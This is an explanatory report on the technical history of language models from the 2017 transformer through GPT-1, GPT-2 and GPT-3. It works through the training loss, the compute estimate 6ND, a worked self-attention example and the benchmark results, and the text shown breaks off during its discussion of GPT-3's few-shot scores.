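# From the transformer to ChatGPT, 2017 to 2022: which steps were new ideas, which were scale, and what set the pace

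## The five years in outline and the terms needed to follow them

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, opened to the public on 30 November 2022. It uses a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and can therefore write one piece at a time. The model is a neural network, a long sequence of multiplications and additions whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. Researchers at Google published the network's design, the transformer, in June 2017.

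The two dates are nearly five and a half years apart. The main steps came from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company.

| Date | Work | Developer | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | Google | A network design that relates all positions in a text to one another at once |
| June 2017 | First paper of the deep learning era on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | OpenAI and DeepMind | A way to train a program from people's choices between pairs of its attempts |
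| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | A transformer that learned from general text first and from one specific task afterwards |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | A transformer that learned by filling in missing words |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | A model of 1.5 billion parameters that attempted tasks without training on them |
| January 2020 | Scaling laws | OpenAI | Formulas for how prediction improves with more parameters, text and computation |
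| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | A model of 175 billion parameters that picked up tasks from a few examples in its input |
| 2021 | Codex | OpenAI | A GPT model with further training on program code |
| 2021 | FLAN | Google | A model with further training on many tasks in the form of instructions |
| Early 2022 | InstructGPT | OpenAI | GPT-3 with further training, including RLHF, to follow instructions |
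| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | A model smaller than GPT-3 that learned from far more text |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | A chatbot open to the public |

Two of the ingredients, the transformer and RLHF, date from the same month but had little to do with each other then. The transformer paper was about translation, while the RLHF paper dealt with simulated robots and video games. Every language model further down the table is a transformer.

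### Language software in 2017

In 2017, a company that wanted software to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones would build a system for that job only. Developers collected examples of the correct behaviour, trained a system to imitate them, and tested it on further examples of the same kind. Translation and summarisation each needed a separate dataset, with the right answers supplied by people. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 paper, still called this the dominant approach and described the resulting systems as "narrow experts".

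Those datasets usually needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each task, according to the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). CoQA, a test in which a system answers a series of questions about a passage, came with more than 127,000. Many things people might want from a computer, such as a critique of a short story, had no such dataset, and each new task required building another.

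Radford and colleagues doubted that training one system on several tasks at once, though promising, would be enough. The two most ambitious attempts they knew of had covered 10 and 17 pairs of a dataset and a training objective. Each pair counts as only one example when a system has to generalise from known tasks to new ones, and machine learning systems needed hundreds to thousands of examples to generalise well.

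Brown and colleagues' second complaint was that a human-level score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, could overstate how well the system did the underlying task. A large network trained on a narrow dataset can come to depend on accidental patterns in the data. For example, a system that sorts reviews might do well because the reviews in its dataset that mention a certain director happen to be positive, and then fail on reviews from elsewhere.

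Some sharing between tasks had already begun. Researchers first computed word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, from large bodies of text and fed them into a separate network for each task. Later they used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, to represent each word in the context of the words around it, but each task still had its own network on top. With GPT-1 and BERT in 2018, developers dropped the separate network and instead took a whole trained transformer and trained it further for each task.

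Pretraining, the first and larger of the two stages, is training on general text without human labels. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In 2018 fine-tuning removed the need for a special network for each task, but each task still needed its own dataset.

### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. GPT-2's tokens came from byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible values of a byte and merges sequences that often occur side by side. The resulting vocabulary had 50,257 entries. A common word gets its own token and a rare one is split into several, so the model can accept any string of characters.

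The model is trained to predict the next token. Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* illustrates this with a sentence by Virginia Woolf, "Intellectual freedom depends upon material things." If each word is one token, the model receives "Intellectual" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "freedom", the actual next word. It then receives "Intellectual freedom" and does the same. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

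| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | freedom | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Intellectual freedom | depends | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Intellectual freedom depends | upon | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Intellectual freedom depends upon | material | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Intellectual freedom depends upon material | things | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The last column holds the prediction error, which researchers call the loss. For one token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. A model that was certain and right would have a loss of zero, and the loss climbs steeply as the probability of the right token approaches zero. For a whole text of T tokens the loss is the average:

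L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

In the example, L is about 2.95. Raising the number e to the power L gives the perplexity, here about 19, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among 19 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of English text, Brown and colleagues reported a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3, compared with a previous best of 35.8 for GPT-2.

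Training lowers the loss. For each batch of text, a procedure called back-propagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and the training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, which is the main practical difference from the datasets of 2017. According to OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications*, the company trained the model "simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text".

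To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. IEEE Spectrum likened GPT-2 to the predictive text on a phone. The procedure is similar, but GPT-2 can draw on much more text for each prediction. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account. With a window of two, the model can no longer use "Intellectual" when it predicts "upon". GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens and GPT-3's held 2,048.

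A model that learns to predict text also learns to do much of what the narrow experts did. Radford and colleagues found web pages in GPT-2's training text that quote a French phrase and then give its English translation. A model can predict the English words on such a page well only if it can translate at least a little.

### Counting the cost of training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes. It is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the estimate of training compute that the field has used since, based on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D.

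When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then needs a pass in the opposite direction to find out how to change the parameters. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, because it has to compute the effect of the parameters on the loss and also the effect of the intermediate results. That adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for the whole run

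C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues put the training of GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10²³ operations, using the exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need 3,640 days, or about ten years. The larger version of BERT took roughly 1/590 as much computation.

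The formula leaves out the part of the attention calculation (the step in which a transformer relates positions in the text to one another) that grows with the length of the context. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this part because it is small in wide networks. By their own expression, it is about 1.4 percent of GPT-3's forward pass. Other designs need a different factor. T5, a Google model, has one half that reads the input and another that writes the output, so each token uses only half the parameters and the 6 becomes a 3. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, allows a range of 5 to 8 depending on architecture. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, it counts just the parameters in use. These adjustments don't affect the comparisons between GPT-style models of 2018 to 2022, where the differences are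 factors of ten or more.

The rule gives parameters and tokens equal weight, so two very different models can take similar amounts of compute to train. RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT, had 355 million parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens in training. A smaller sibling of GPT-3 had 2.65 billion parameters and processed 300 billion. Brown and colleagues put the training compute at 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the first and 4.8 × 10²¹ for the second. Chinchilla, at 70 billion parameters, was well under half the size of GPT-3, yet *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists it at 1.34 trillion tokens and 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice GPT-3's compute. A parameter count alone is thus a poor measure of how much compute a model took to train. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper, gives a different answer from Kaplan's to the separate question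 of how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens.

The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses it for both stages. A single pass over 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each covers 50 million tokens, which for a model like GPT-3 takes one six-thousandth of the compute used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, because the model must first generate the text it trains on. Even so, once the pretrained model existed, a shortage of computing power could hardly have delayed a fine-tuning stage of this size.

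### What makes a system ChatGPT-like

In this report, a ChatGPT-like system is a general language model that is tuned to carry out requests, holds a dialogue over several turns, and is open to the public. A laboratory can have some of these four parts without the others.

The architecture is the plan of the calculation, which the designers fix before training starts. The GPT series uses a decoder-only transformer, which bases each prediction only on the preceding text. Pretraining, which takes nearly all the compute, turns this plan into a base model. A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with a second question, since questions often come in lists on the web.

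Tuning changes how a language model behaves. In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune the model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it follows new ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the language model further to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

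Release is a company's decision about what to make public, which can be much less than its research has produced. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model for fear of malicious use and released a much smaller one. GPT-3, in May 2020, had the transformer architecture and pretraining, but its developers deliberately left out fine-tuning to see what the model could do from its input alone.

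The path from the transformer to ChatGPT is likely to be used as an example of how long an AI idea takes to become a product. The usual answer is about five years, counted from the transformer, but that starting point is open to dispute. Gundersen points out that in 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word, and he sees no real conceptual difference between that model and today's largest ones. Counted from 2003, the idea took nineteen years. For much of that time, researchers favored n-gram models, which estimate the next word from counts of short word sequences. In 2012 two researchers in the field still blamed this on neural models taking several weeks to train.

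Gundersen's comparison holds for the training objective but not for the network, and he grants that much else had to be developed before such models worked in practice. Someone who takes the idea to be a model tuned to follow instructions could count from InstructGPT and get less than a year. All three counts end on the same day in November 2022, but they differ because each measures the age of a different part of the system.

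## The transformer and what it replaced

Before 2017, most neural networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running list of numbers, the hidden state, that represents what it has read so far. At step t it combines the current token's vector, x_t, with the hidden state from the step before:

h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

The function f has the same parameters at every step. The most successful kind of recurrent network was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997. It carries a second list of numbers, called the memory. At each step it calculates gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add.

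A translation system used two such networks. The encoder read the source sentence, and the decoder wrote the translation one word at a time, starting from the encoder's result.

This design had two drawbacks. The first was that it was slow. The fiftieth hidden state depends on the forty-ninth, which depends on the forty-eighth, so a graphics processor (GPU) that can do thousands of multiplications at once still has to work through a sentence one word at a time. Developers could train on many sentences side by side, but memory limited how many long ones would fit. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) spread the layers of their network over eight GPUs, so that the third encoder layer could start on the first word while the second went on to the next. They would have preferred every layer to read the sentence in both directions, but such a layer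 has to finish the whole sentence before the next can begin. Only two GPUs would have been working at a time, so they read in both directions only in the bottom layer. Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) reported in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* that translation models typically needed days to weeks of GPU time, which made a thorough search for better settings too expensive.

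The second problem was that information faded over distance. Information about the first word of a 50-word sentence has passed through 49 updates by the time the network has read the last word. If each update kept 95 percent of it (an invented figure), about 8 percent would be left. The training signal has to travel back along the same chain, so the network also has trouble learning that two distant words are related.

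### Attention as an aid to a recurrent network

In the simplest translators, the decoder received the whole source sentence as one vector of fixed size. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was the bottleneck, so they kept the encoder's hidden state at every source word. Before the decoder wrote each word, a small network scored each source state against the decoder's current state. The system turned the scores into weights that add up to 1 and gave the decoder the weighted average of the source states, a method called attention. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight moved from "Area" back to "Economic" and then to "European".

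Bahdanau and colleagues measured the effect of attention in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the words and short phrases of a human one. Among models trained on English-French sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. The plain model got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the one with attention showed little decline. In one test sentence, the plain model translated a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker" as a right based on his state of health.

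Attention shortened the path between source and translation, but both halves of the system were still recurrent, so they had to process their sentences word by word. Two later designs, ByteNet and ConvS2S, replaced recurrence with convolutions, which combine each word with its near neighbours and can process all positions at once. But the number of operations needed to connect two words still grew with the distance between them.

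### Self-attention step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed both recurrence and convolution. In their transformer, the words of a sentence also attend to one another, which is called self-attention. Each token starts as a vector, of 512 numbers in the standard model. The network multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. For a given token, the calculation then runs as follows:

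1. Take the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives one score per token.
2. Divide each score by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key.
3. Apply the softmax function: raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1.
4. Use these results as weights and add up the values.

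With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Take the first three words of the Woolf sentence, with invented vectors and keys of length 4, so that √d_k is 2.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| freedom | (0, 2, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 2) |
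| depends | (2, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |

For "depends", the calculation gives these weights:

| Compared with | Dot product | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| freedom | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 |
| depends | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The output is 0.11 × (1, 0) + 0.84 × (0, 2) + 0.04 × (1, 1), or about (0.16, 1.73). The new vector for "depends" therefore comes mostly from "freedom", its subject. In a real model, training finds matrices that produce useful weights.

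Without the division by 2, the weight on "freedom" would have been 0.98. Keys with more dimensions tend to give larger dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when scores are large, small changes in the parameters barely change the softmax's output, so training stalls. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores in a moderate range.

A decoder also needs a mask. During training the whole correct sentence is in memory, and a model that could use the third word to predict the third word would learn nothing. The mask sets every score for a later token to minus infinity, which becomes a weight of zero. In the example, "freedom" has scaled scores of 1, 1 and 2, and without a mask it would take 58 percent of its new vector from "depends". With the mask, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The model can then predict every token in a training text in a single pass, using only earlier tokens for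 each prediction. The trained model still has to write new text one token at a time.

A single set of attention weights blends everything into one average, so the transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The standard model had eight heads with keys of length 64, which together took about as much computation as one full-size head. One head scored 0.9 BLEU lower than the best setting, and 32 heads also did slightly worse than eight. In a trained model, Vaswani and colleagues found heads that linked "making" to "more difficult" several words later, and others that appeared to link "its" to the noun it stood for.

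Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so each word would get the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". The transformer therefore adds a position signal to each token's starting vector. This signal is a pattern of sine and cosine values at different wavelengths, unique to each place in the text. A version that learned its position signals did almost exactly as well.

After attention, each token's vector passes separately through a small two-layer network. Attention and this network together form one transformer layer, and the encoder and decoder each had six. Each decoder layer also had a third part that attended to the encoder's output, much as in the 2014 system.

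Self-attention connects any two tokens in one step, but it has to compare every token with every other. For n tokens with vectors of length d, the work in a self-attention layer grows as n² × d, compared with n × d² in a recurrent layer. Ignoring constant factors, 50 tokens with vectors of length 512 take 1.3 million operations in a self-attention layer and 13.1 million in a recurrent one. At 5,120 tokens, self-attention would take about ten times as many operations as recurrence.

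### The translation experiments

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on two standard datasets, one of 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and one of 36 million English-French pairs. They used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours to train, and the big model, with 213 million, took three and a half days. The table compares both models with earlier systems, and "ensemble" there means a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined.

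| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Training FLOP, German | Training FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM translator (GNMT) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
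| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In translation into German, the base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a third of the compute of the system that had used the least. The big model scored another 1.1 points higher but took as much compute as GNMT. In translation into French, the base model scored below every earlier system in the table, while the big model scored highest with about a fifth of the compute of the best earlier single model. The big model's French score is uncertain, because the paper gives 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. The lower number would put it behind the ConvS2S ensemble.

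Vaswani and colleagues estimated the compute figures by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each. Even if the estimates are off, these runs were small by later standards. GPT-3 took roughly 14,000 times as much compute as the big transformer.

Training soon became even faster. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Edunov and colleagues matched the 2017 English-German result in under five hours on eight GPUs by using lower-precision arithmetic and larger batches. On 128 GPUs they reached 29.3 BLEU in 85 minutes.

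### New and borrowed parts

Much of the transformer came from earlier work. Attention and the division into encoder and decoder dated from 2014, as did the Adam optimiser, a rule for how far to shift each parameter at each training step. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that deep networks remain trainable, came from image recognition in 2015. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard range, followed in 2016. Wu and colleagues had already used attention, residual connections and Adam in their LSTM translator. Self-attention had precedents too. In 2016 a group that included Jakob Uszkoreit, later one of the transformer's eight authors, used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

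The new step, proposed by Uszkoreit, was to build a complete translation system from attention, with no recurrent or convolutional layers. Noam Shazeer contributed the use of several attention heads and the division by √d_k. Using several heads also mattered beyond the transformer, as Chen, Firat and colleagues at Google, including two of the transformer's authors, found when they tried to separate the architecture from the techniques that came with it. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), they gave an LSTM translator several attention heads, layer normalisation and the transformer's training methods. It scored 28.49 in German and 41.00 in French, compared with 27.94 and 40.73 for their own run of the big transformer. Without layer normalisation, training broke down in both models.

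So a good part of the 2017 gain in translation quality came from techniques that also worked with recurrence. The transformer's clearer advantage was training speed. The improved LSTM needed about 10 percent fewer operations per sentence than the big transformer, yet each GPU processed only 30 training examples a second instead of 50. Chen and colleagues made up the difference by using 32 GPUs instead of 16. A laboratory could buy enough extra GPUs for a model of that size, but the added cost would rise with every larger model. Niki Parmar, another of the 2017 authors, told Dawson (2023), in *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT*, that the important components were parallel computation across all the words and the ability to relate any two of them. For sentences of ordinary length, the 2018 comparison supports the importance of parallel computation more strongly than that of relating any two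 words.

Chen and colleagues also combined the encoder of each design with the decoder of the other. A transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder scored 41.12 in French, and the reverse combination scored 39.92. They concluded that the transformer was better at encoding the source text and the recurrent network was better at generating the translation. These results gave little reason to choose the transformer's decoder as the half to build on.

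### From translation to a decoder-only model

Each translation model in the 2017 paper started from random parameters and learned one language pair from matched sentences. Vaswani and colleagues trained separate models for the only other task, parsing, which is the analysis of a sentence's grammatical structure. They did no pretraining on general text and had no dialogue system. Their models ranged from 28 to 213 million parameters, and they remarked that bigger ones were better, "as expected", but made no prediction about scale. Ashish Vaswani told Dawson in 2023 that he had been looking for a universal model to bring together all kinds of data. The paper supports his recollection, since it names images, audio and video as next steps, but none of its experiments tested the idea.

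The version of the transformer that the GPT series would use appeared seven months later, in January 2018. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) wanted a model to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from the article's sources and web search results, which often ran to tens of thousands of words. A simpler program first picked out the most relevant paragraphs. The standard transformer worked best with 500 to 1,000 tokens of this text and failed to learn with 2,000.

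Liu and colleagues dropped the encoder, which removed almost half the parameters. They joined the source text and the article into one sequence, separated by a special token, and trained the decoder to predict every next token, including those of the source text. This turned translation and summarisation into text continuation. The decoder-only model could train on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens before the GPU's 16 gigabytes of memory ran out, and a version with compressed attention could handle 11,000.

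Switching to a decoder-only model was not enough to improve the articles. On ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the real article, the decoder-only model scored 33.6 with 4,000 tokens, and the standard transformer scored 34.2 with 500. The best result, 38.8, required both compressed attention and mixture-of-experts layers. An LSTM scored only 12.7, but it was very small, with two layers and hidden states of 128 numbers, so the gap is weak evidence about recurrence.

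Some of the output resembles that of today's language models. The models learned to write people's names in other scripts, such as Hindi, often correctly, without being trained to do so. Liu and colleagues also trained a model to write whole articles from a title alone. Given "Wings over Kansas", the name of an aviation website, it produced fluent articles about a pop album, a festival and a film, none of which existed. The training was still supervised and limited to one task, with 1.9 million Wikipedia articles as the right answers. OpenAI used the same decoder-only design for GPT-1 that June, but trained it on general text first.

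## From GPT-1 to GPT-3

GPT-1's combination of pretraining and fine-tuning was older than the transformer. Dai and Le had already applied it to LSTMs at Google in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015). They pretrained the network on unlabelled text, either as an ordinary language model, which predicts the next word, or as an autoencoder, which turns a whole document into one vector and then has to reproduce the document from it. They then fine-tuned the network as a classifier on labelled examples.

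Dai and Le mainly tested their methods by classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. An LSTM that started from random parameters got 13.5 percent of the test reviews wrong. Language-model pretraining cut the error to 7.64 percent in the results table (8.98 in the paper's text), and the autoencoder cut it to 7.24 percent, just below the previous best of 7.42. On a smaller set of one-sentence reviews, neither method helped until Dai and Le added text from elsewhere. Adding 7.9 million Amazon film reviews cut the autoencoder's error from 20.3 to 16.7 percent. Dai and Le favoured the autoencoder and suspected that predicting the next few words was too short-term a goal, but OpenAI later built the GPT series on next-word prediction.

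Ramachandran, Liu and Le extended the method to translation in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016). They trained one language model on each language and used the two models to initialise the encoder and the decoder, because a decoder without its encoder is essentially a language model. In 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, although they had given the network no labels.

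ULMFiT and ELMo, two more systems with pretrained recurrent language models, appeared in early 2018. ULMFiT fine-tuned the language model to classify text, while ELMo passed the model's hidden states to a separate network for each task. Generative pretraining was therefore at least two and a half years old when GPT-1 appeared.

### GPT-1: pretraining with a transformer

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a 12-layer decoder-only transformer of 117 million parameters. They expected the transformer to make better use of distant context, so they trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, chosen for their long unbroken passages. ELMo's training text was about the same size, but its sentences were in random order.

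To fine-tune GPT-1, OpenAI's researchers added one output layer and converted each task's inputs into sequences of tokens. To test whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two with a separator token. For a multiple-choice question, they made one sequence per answer, containing the passage, the question and that answer, and compared the model's scores. Only the output layer and the separ
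 tokens added new parameters. Three passes over the labelled examples were enough for most tasks.

GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 datasets. On RACE, a set of English exam questions for Chinese schools, accuracy rose from 53.3 to 59.0 percent. It did worst on RTE, a small dataset of 2,490 sentence pairs, where it scored 56.0 percent, compared with 61.7 for an earlier LSTM system.

Radford and colleagues also removed one ingredient at a time and averaged the scores on eight tasks:

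| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Transformer with pretraining | 74.7 |
| LSTM with pretraining | 69.1 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 59.9 |

Pretraining added 14.8 points and the transformer added 5.6. The second figure may overstate the transformer's contribution, since the LSTM it was compared with had only one layer. On this evidence, most of GPT-1's gain came from pretraining, the older of its two main ideas.

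In a smaller experiment that foreshadowed GPT-2, the researchers tested the pretrained model on several tasks without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, for example, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Results improved steadily as pretraining went on, so the model was partly learning each task from next-word prediction alone.

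The paper has no figure for training compute, but its details allow an estimate. The books came to roughly a billion words, and the model went through them 100 times, which makes about 100 billion tokens:

6 × (1.17 × 10⁸) × (1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about three times the compute of the big translation transformer of 2017.

### GPT-2: tasks without fine-tuning

GPT-2 kept GPT-1's training objective and nearly all of its design. Radford and colleagues moved the layer normalisation to the start of each part of a layer, added one more at the end of the network, and adjusted the random starting values to suit deeper networks. They also doubled the context window and enlarged the vocabulary. They trained models in four sizes, from 117 million parameters, the same as GPT-1, to 1.5 billion.

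The larger change was in how they used the model. A system for one task has to estimate p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A general system also has to take the task into account:

p(output | input, task)

Earlier researchers had shown that the text itself can specify the task. For example, a single string can contain an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French translation. In principle, a model can learn translation just by predicting the next word in such strings. In practice, early experiments showed that large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with supervised training.

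Radford and colleagues bet that ordinary prose on the web already contained enough examples of tasks for a model to learn them. They cited the ability of Liu and colleagues' Wikipedia model to translate names as an inspiration.

This called for varied text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was far larger than any existing training set, but many of its pages were unintelligible. The researchers therefore used Reddit's users as a filter, collecting the pages from all outgoing links that had received at least three karma, Reddit's measure of net approval. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, from 45 million links. They removed Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

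Without further training, GPT-2 beat the previous best results on 7 of 8 language-modelling datasets, but its results on other tasks were much weaker. In the table, F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA), F1 | 55 | 89 for people |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system without matched sentence pairs |
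| News summaries, average ROUGE | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions), percent correct | 4.1 | 30 to 50 for systems that search documents |

To get GPT-2 to summarize an article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after it. Without this hint the score fell by 6.4 points, so a few characters of text could switch the model to a different task. For translation, they gave GPT-2 several English sentences with their French versions, followed by a new sentence. They also put examples before factual questions. GPT-3 later made this method of putting examples in the prompt famous.

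The translation score is more impressive than it looks, because the researchers had tried to remove all non-English pages and only 10 megabytes of French remained. They still judged the model's performance on tasks without fine-tuning to be "far from use-able". But the results suggested that a larger model would do better. The largest of the four models answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest, and it had not yet learned all it could from the text.

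Radford and colleagues did not publish the training compute or the number of passes over the data. At about four bytes per token, 40 gigabytes is 10 billion tokens. One pass with the largest model would therefore take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than all of GPT-1's training by the estimate above.

### GPT-3: learning a task from the prompt

Brown and colleagues described their method as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2's. The main change to the network was to limit attention in alternate layers to nearby tokens, using a sparse form of attention that OpenAI had developed earlier. The new research was mostly in the testing. GPT-2 had given poor results when prompted with examples, and the GPT-3 team tested whether a larger model would make better use of them.

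In-context learning is their term for doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the parameters. They tested it in three settings:

- Zero-shot: the prompt contains an instruction but no examples.
- One-shot: it contains an instruction and one example.
- Few-shot: it contains as many examples as fit into the context window, usually 10 to 100, sometimes with an instruction.

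One of their tasks was to recover a word with random symbols or spaces inserted between its letters. In the shortened few-shot prompt below, the last line is from the paper and the first two are invented.

```
b.r!i/d g.e = bridge
w!i n/t.e!r = winter
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =
```

The most likely next text is "succession". The real prompts had 100 examples. For standard datasets, the researchers drew the examples at random from the task's training set, usually with a new draw for each test question. On multiple-choice tasks, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so it didn't have to write anything.

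OpenAI trained eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of the same mixture of text. Any large difference in their scores should therefore come from size and the extra compute it requires. On some tasks the difference was very large. The table gives few-shot accuracy in percent for four of the eight models.

| Task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
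|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| SAT word analogies | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 65.2 |

Random guessing on the five-option analogies gives 20 percent, and American college applicants had averaged 57. Scores on all three tasks jump with the largest model, but that model has about 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, while the other steps in size are all less than threefold.

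Memorisation can hardly explain GPT-3's arithmetic. The model solved 80 percent of 2,000 three-digit addition problems, but when Brown and colleagues searched the training text for those problems, they found only 17. Many of its mistakes were ones people also make, such as failing to carry a 1.

The examples in the prompt mattered most for the artificial word tasks. With no example, the largest model removed the inserted symbols from 8 percent of words, compared with 45 percent with one example and 67 percent with 100. Smaller models gained less from examples and sometimes did worse with them. In the LAMBADA test, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 often continued the sentence instead of ending it. When Brown and colleagues showed GPT-3 examples with a blank in place of the last word, its accuracy rose from 76 to 86 percent, but the smallest model's accuracy fell by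 almost 20 points with the same format.

Size made little difference on two other tasks. In WiC, the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and none of the other prompt wordings the researchers tried did well. A fine-tuned BERT with about 1/500 of the parameters had reached 69.6 percent. In the second round of ANLI, the model has to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-3 scored 34.0 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing and 50.7 percent for the best fine-tuned model. Both tasks require comparing two pieces of text, which GPT-3 often did poorly.

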